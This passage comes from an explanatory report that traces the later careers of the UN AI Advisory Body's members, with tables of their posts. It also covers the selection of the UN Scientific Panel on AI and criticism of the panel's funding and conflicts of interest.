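This is hard to reconcile with the Fortaleza ruling. The main reason to care whether a fake looks real is that it might fool people, and the court had said earlier that this did not matter. The problem remains even if a court can require realism, which is about how a video looks, and ignore the potential to mislead, which is about what viewers come to believe. In the football case another judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, had argued for keeping the strict reading. He thought inventing speech for someone was unlawful in itself, even if the fake was meant to help them.

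These are the court's rulings, not Aranha's own. The clearest records of her own judicial work are cases in which she was rapporteur, the judge who prepares a case and presents it to the others. In one, decided on 4 December 2025, the court approved two parties' application to form a federation, according to TSE (2025). In another, reported in TSE's *Informativo de Jurisprudência* (2026) for early April, the court upheld a former congressman's 14-year prison sentence for electoral corruption and other crimes in the 1998 elections. Neither case involved AI. Outside the courtroom, she warned in August 2026 about the use of AI in politics and defended voters' right to authenticity, according to Meio News' *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA* (2026). Her remarks are not legally binding, but they suggest how she thinks about such cases.

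### Carme Artigas leaves government

Artigas left government while co-chairing the Advisory Body. As Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, she also presided over the country's new AI supervision agency. In early December 2023 she led the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, because Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. She announced her resignation on 19 December, less than two months after Guterres had appointed her to the Body, and said she was returning to the private sector. She was therefore out of government for most of the members' work on the final report.

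Artigas is now a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, where she studies AI and geopolitics, and at ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, where she works on AI ethics, according to South Summit's conference biography, *Carme Artigas*. ADIA Lab's *Carme Artigas* also lists the Harvard fellowship. Neither post carries public authority, so she was speaking as an outside expert when she argued against an international AI agency in November 2024.

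The conference biography gives both 2024 and 2025 as the end of her UN role; the earlier date fits the Advisory Body's twelve-month mandate. It also states that the UN General Assembly adopted the final report in September 2024, but the document governments adopted was the Global Digital Compact.

### Advisory posts in Italy, the EU and Kenya

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, chaired Italy's commission on AI and information. He took over in January 2024, after former prime minister Giuliano Amato resigned. The commission advised the prime minister's office on how AI would affect journalism and publishing. It could recommend measures, but only the government and parliament could turn them into law.

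Marietje Schaake chaired one of four working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Her group dealt with how AI companies should manage risk internally. The European Commission announced the chairs on 30 September 2024, eleven days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The finished code came out in July 2025.

Schaake's role was also advisory, but it was more closely tied to binding law than Benanti's. The AI Act imposes legal duties on the companies that make these models, and the code describes a way to meet them. A company that refuses to sign must show its compliance in another way. The drafters could therefore influence what companies do, but the Commission kept the power to enforce the Act.

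Philip Thigo became Kenya's special envoy on technology. He was an adviser to the Kenyan government when he joined the Advisory Body, so he probably became envoy later, although the date is less clear. An envoy represents the country in international talks and in dealings with technology companies. Thigo can influence what Kenya asks for, but he can't regulate companies or commit the country to a treaty on his own.

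### The other five officials

Omar Al Olama had been the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI since 2017, so if he still holds the post, it is not a new appointment. His government can make binding policy, which gives him more direct power than any of the advisers above. He Ruimin was a senior official for AI and digital technology in Singapore's government. An official in that position can shape how the state itself uses AI, but ministers are accountable for the policy.

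Latifa Al-Abdulkarim sat on Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, whose members the king appoints to four-year terms. The council can only propose laws and give advice, though it is often called a parliament. The king named a new council in 2024, so her title from 2023 may be out of date.

Anna Christmann, a Green politician, coordinated aerospace policy for the German government. This was a political post, so she can't have kept it after the Greens left the government in May 2025. Jimena Viveros was chief of staff and legal adviser to a judge at Mexico's Supreme Court. She has since joined the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international group of experts whose recommendations are not binding.

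In the table, "appointment" is the date a post began, and the member may have since left it. "As appointed" means the same as in the previous table.

| Member | Post when appointed | Latest post found | Authority of latest post | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haksoo Ko | Chair, PIPC | Law professor, Seoul National University; senior fellow, Future of Privacy Forum | None | Undated (after he left the PIPC in 2025) |
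| Estela Aranha | Special adviser, Brazil's justice ministry | Judge, Superior Electoral Court | Binding | August 2026 |
| Carme Artigas | Secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, Spain | Senior fellow, Belfer Center and ADIA Lab | None | Undated (2025 or later) |
| Paolo Benanti | Professor, Pontifical Gregorian University | Chair, Italy's commission on AI and information | Advisory | January 2024 (appointment) |
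| Marietje Schaake | Stanford University | Chair, working group on the EU code of practice, until July 2025 | Advisory | September 2024 (appointment) |
| Philip Thigo | Adviser, Kenyan government | Special envoy on technology, Kenya | Diplomatic | Undated |
| Omar Al Olama | Minister for AI, United Arab Emirates | As appointed | Executive | October 2023 |
| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Member, Saudi Shura Council | As appointed | Advisory | October 2023 |
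| He Ruimin | Senior AI and digital official, Singapore | As appointed | Executive, under ministers | October 2023 |
| Anna Christmann | Aerospace coordinator, German government | As appointed, until May 2025 at the latest | None known now | October 2023 |
| Jimena Viveros | Chief of staff to a judge, Mexico's Supreme Court | Member, Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain | Advisory | Undated |

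## Did the members move into the UN's new AI bodies, and what did the researchers and campaigners do?

None of the Advisory Body's 39 members sits on the Scientific Panel they recommended. Of the members, Amandeep Singh Gill has the clearest role in the new arrangements, as his office helps run both the panel and the Global Dialogue. Among the researchers and campaigners, Yi Zeng and Abeba Birhane each went on to lead a new organisation. Most of the others were professors and may well have stayed in their posts.

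### Two lists with no name in common

None of the 39 Advisory Body members appears in the UN's *Panel Members*, but some employers have had people on both bodies. Google had James Manyika on the Advisory Body and has Joëlle Barral, of Google DeepMind, on the panel. Microsoft had Natasha Crampton and now has Girmaw Abebe Tadesse. The University of Tokyo, the University of Pretoria and ETH Zurich also appear on both lists, with different people.

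The counts of company staff and officials in this table are based on the UN's short biographies, and several panel members have more than one job.

| | Advisory Body | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 39 | 40 |
| Who appointed them | The Secretary-General | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
| Candidates | More than 2,000 | More than 2,600 |
| Term | Twelve months | Three years |
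| Task | Advise on how to govern AI | Assess the evidence about AI every year, leaving out military uses |
| Countries | 33 | 37 |
| Members working for companies | 6 | At least 7 |
| Members from a government, parliament, court or regulator | 9 | None listed |
| Co-chairs | Carme Artigas, James Manyika | Yoshua Bengio, Maria Ressa |

Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's members elected them at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026.

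### How the UN chose the panel

The UN took applications from more than 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Gill's office, ODET, reviewed them. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the first test was expertise in AI and related fields. The UN then looked for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, took governments' nominations into account and allowed no more than two members of any nationality. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reported that Guterres put forward 40 names on 4 February 2026 and that the General Assembly appointed all of them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Like the members of the Advisory Body, they serve in a personal capacity.

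The FAQ does not explain why no former member is on the panel, and neither does Guterres's statement on the appointments, *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Neither document names the unsuccessful candidates, so it is unclear how many of the 39 applied.

How surprising the members' absence is depends on how many of them applied. About one candidate in 65 succeeded. If all 39 members had applied and each had only that chance, it would still be slightly more likely than not that none of them got in. But people who had already advised the UN on AI should have had better odds than the average candidate, so their complete absence is quite surprising if most of them applied, though not if only four or five did.

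The US representative, Lovelace, told the General Assembly that the Trump administration was concerned about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the American radio station WIND-AM reported. The complaint has some merit, because the UN published its criteria but not how it had ranked the candidates against them. But Lovelace also said that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies, so a more open procedure would probably not have gained its support. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

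### Amandeep Singh Gill and ODET

Gill had been the Secretary-General's technology envoy since June 2022. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the envoy's office into ODET, according to the UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. Gill became its head on 1 January 2025, with the title of Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. This post came later, but he was essentially still running the same office under a new name, with a firmer mandate from governments and more to do.

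As envoy, Gill mainly worked to carry out Guterres's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and served as the UN's first contact on digital technology for governments, companies and campaigners. He now also guides implementation of the Global Digital Compact and advises the UN's leaders on what new technologies mean for their work, according to the UN's *Who we are*. He coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat as well.

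Gill has twice helped an expert group whose proposals led towards a job he later held. In 2018 and 2019 he ran the secretariat of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, whose report described what a future technology envoy might do, and three years later he became the envoy. He then sat on the Advisory Body, which asked for an AI office in the UN Secretariat, and he now heads the office that does much of that work. This needn't be improper, because someone who has spent years on an idea is often well suited to carry it out, but it does mean that the UN's outside advice on which offices it needed came partly from within the UN.

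Governments were reluctant to leave the Scientific Panel's secretariat to ODET alone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They wanted to draw on other UN agencies that work on AI, and the secretariat now includes people from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. It provides logistical, administrative and other support. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the panel's findings do not need its approval.

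Gill still held the post in September 2026, but he may not for much longer, because a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and will presumably want a say in who advises on technology. ODET's work could also change, because governments will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that a little-noticed decision about the review's scope could settle much of the UN's role in technology before Guterres's successor takes office.

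### A former member questions the panel's independence

Virginia Dignum, the Advisory Body member from Umeå University in Sweden, became one of the public critics of the UN Scientific Panel on AI in July 2026. Two days after the panel presented its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not tell how the panel kept its distance from companies and governments.

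Part of their complaint is about the panel's funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The report lists the funders but does not give the amounts or any conditions attached. The UN requires panel members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the report contained no declarations from individual members. Tucker and colleagues add that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

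The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Scientific Panel to publish every member's declaration and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the resolution that created the panel did not settle how it would make its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. This helps explain why the panel lacked rules on conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, an assembly of all member states decides those rules.

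They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can trace a government's money to a particular piece of work. And they want a clear separation between the panel's scientists and their secretariat at ODET, which means one former member of the Advisory Body is asking the UN to keep another former member's office further from the panel.

Some of the criticism could also apply to the Advisory Body. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". The Advisory Body, whose members included Dignum, had used much the same formula in its final report. The objection is still fair, because the panel's mandate includes recording where scientists disagree, whereas the Advisory Body had to agree on some advice. Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they ask whether governments might filter the panel's text,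 as governments do with the IPCC's summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line. The UN had already stated in its FAQ that it does not review or approve the findings. It is harder to say how far the panel controls its own agenda, because the date of the Global Dialogue determines when it must report.

### The allegations of September 2026

The argument about funders resumed in a more serious form on 25 September 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that an investigation by Byline Times, a British news outlet, had found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

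As with the industry members of the Advisory Body, a conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed the text. But the investigation strengthens the case Tucker and colleagues made in July. If the UN had published the members' declarations from the start, people could have looked up relevant ties, and the panel would have been better able to answer questions about them.

The allegations are about the panel, and no former member of the Advisory Body sits on it. It is less clear whether any of the donors is a former member. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, but that alone does not connect him to the panel.

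### Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. He was using the title of director by 19 September 2024, the day the Advisory Body published its final report. In an essay dated that day, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, Zeng (2024) called for a global framework for AI safety with the UN as the main channel, and for joint research on catastrophic and existential risks. His UN biography for the Advisory Body lists many positions but not the one at Beijing-AISI, so he probably took it up after his appointment to the Advisory Body.

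Beijing-AISI researches AI safety and tries to connect that research with companies' self-regulation and government oversight. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to Beijing Normal University. That gives Zeng access to officials who can act on his advice, though it presumably also limits how freely the institute can criticise them. He also directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", which means ensuring that AI systems more capable than people still do what people intend.

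Zeng has kept up his international work. Beijing Normal University reported that in 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chaired the launch of a research network on AI development and governance. He was still dean when he lectured at Peking University on 5 November 2025, according to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*.

### Abeba Birhane's lab in Dublin

Abeba Birhane was a senior adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation when Guterres appointed her. On 28 November 2024, soon after the Advisory Body's mandate ended, she launched the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Its researchers audit particular AI models and their training datasets. They also planned to study whether companies have captured the process of regulating AI, according to the college.

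Birhane's lab started with a grant of nearly €1.5 million from the AI Collaborative, Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation, according to Silicon Republic's *An expert group to keep AI accountable launched at Trinity* (2024). The AI Collaborative is an initiative of the Omidyar Group, so the lab and the Scientific Panel get some of their money from the same group of philanthropies. Tech Policy Press, which published Dignum's criticism of the panel's funding, has also received Omidyar money. These links suggest that it is hard to fund independent work on AI without money made in technology, though they don't discredit any of the recipients.

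The AI Accountability Lab says it has since won another grant, from the European AI & Society Fund, to develop an auditing method that combines computational tests with theories of justice and existing regulation. Birhane is now an assistant professor at Trinity and sits on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, according to Responsible AI UK's *Dr Abeba Birhane*. Her main job, though, is now to examine AI systems, which the Advisory Body never did. The MacArthur Foundation's *Assessing AI's Service to Humanity* quotes her as finding this kind of work "much more rewarding", partly because it has immediate consequences for marginalised communities.

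### Dignum, Nelson and the others

Dignum was still a professor at Umeå in July 2026, and she leads the university's AI Policy Lab. Her UN biography mentions the lab, but the UN revised some members' biographies after the appointments, so the mention does not show whether the lab is older than her UN role.

Before she joined the Advisory Body, Alondra Nelson was acting director of the White House's science and technology office, where she worked on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of principles for protecting people from harmful automated systems. No later main post is known.

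Several of the other researchers had government or international roles alongside their university jobs. Arisa Ema sat on the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye helped the African Union draft its AI strategy, and Craig Ramlal was a technical adviser on AI policy in the Caribbean. Zhang Linghan was on an expert committee of China's industry ministry. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem had led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and she chaired UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology. Wendy Hall had co-chaired the British government's 2017 AI review. Researchers like these can gain or lose much influence without changing employer, so their main jobs are a poor guide to what they did next.

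Anna Abramova, Andreas Krause and Petri Myllymäki had leading roles at research centres in Moscow, Zurich and Helsinki, respectively. Maria Vanina Martinez Posse held a research fellowship in Barcelona. Fellowships are usually temporary, so her title is one of the most likely to be out of date.

Three of the researchers and campaigners worked mainly outside universities. Nighat Dad ran Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, which campaigns on privacy, free speech and online violence against women. Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian lawyer, was vice-chair of the advisory group for North Africa's Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy. Rahaf Harfoush led the Red Thread Institute of Digital Culture and was a member of France's National Digital Council.

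In the table, "nothing later found" means that a search found no newer main post. "Not checked" means that the member's career after October 2023 was not researched, so it is not evidence that they stayed in the same job.

| Member | Post when appointed | Latest post found | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | Under-Secretary-General and head of ODET | September 2026 |
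| Yi Zeng | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | As appointed; also dean, Beijing-AISI | November 2025 |
| Abeba Birhane | Senior adviser, Mozilla Foundation | Assistant professor and head of the AI Accountability Lab, Trinity College Dublin | 2026 |
| Virginia Dignum | Professor, Umeå University | As appointed; also head of the AI Policy Lab | July 2026 |
| Alondra Nelson | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study | Nothing later found | October 2023 |
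| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Nothing later found | October 2023 |
| Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | Professor, University of Pretoria | Nothing later found | October 2023 |
| Anna Abramova | Director, MGIMO AI Centre | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Nighat Dad | Executive director, Digital Rights Foundation | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Mohamed Farahat | Legal consultant; vice-chair, North Africa Internet Governance Forum's advisory group | Not checked | October 2023 |
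| Wendy Hall | Professor, University of Southampton | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Rahaf Harfoush | Digital anthropologist | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Andreas Krause | Professor, ETH Zurich | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Maria Vanina Martinez Posse | Research fellow, IIIA-CSIC | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Petri Myllymäki | Professor, University of Helsinki | Not checked | October 2023 |
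| Seydina Moussa Ndiaye | Lecturer, Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Craig Ramlal | Head of the control systems group, University of the West Indies | Not checked | October 2023 |
| Zhang Linghan | Professor, China University of Political Science and Law | Not checked | October 2023 |
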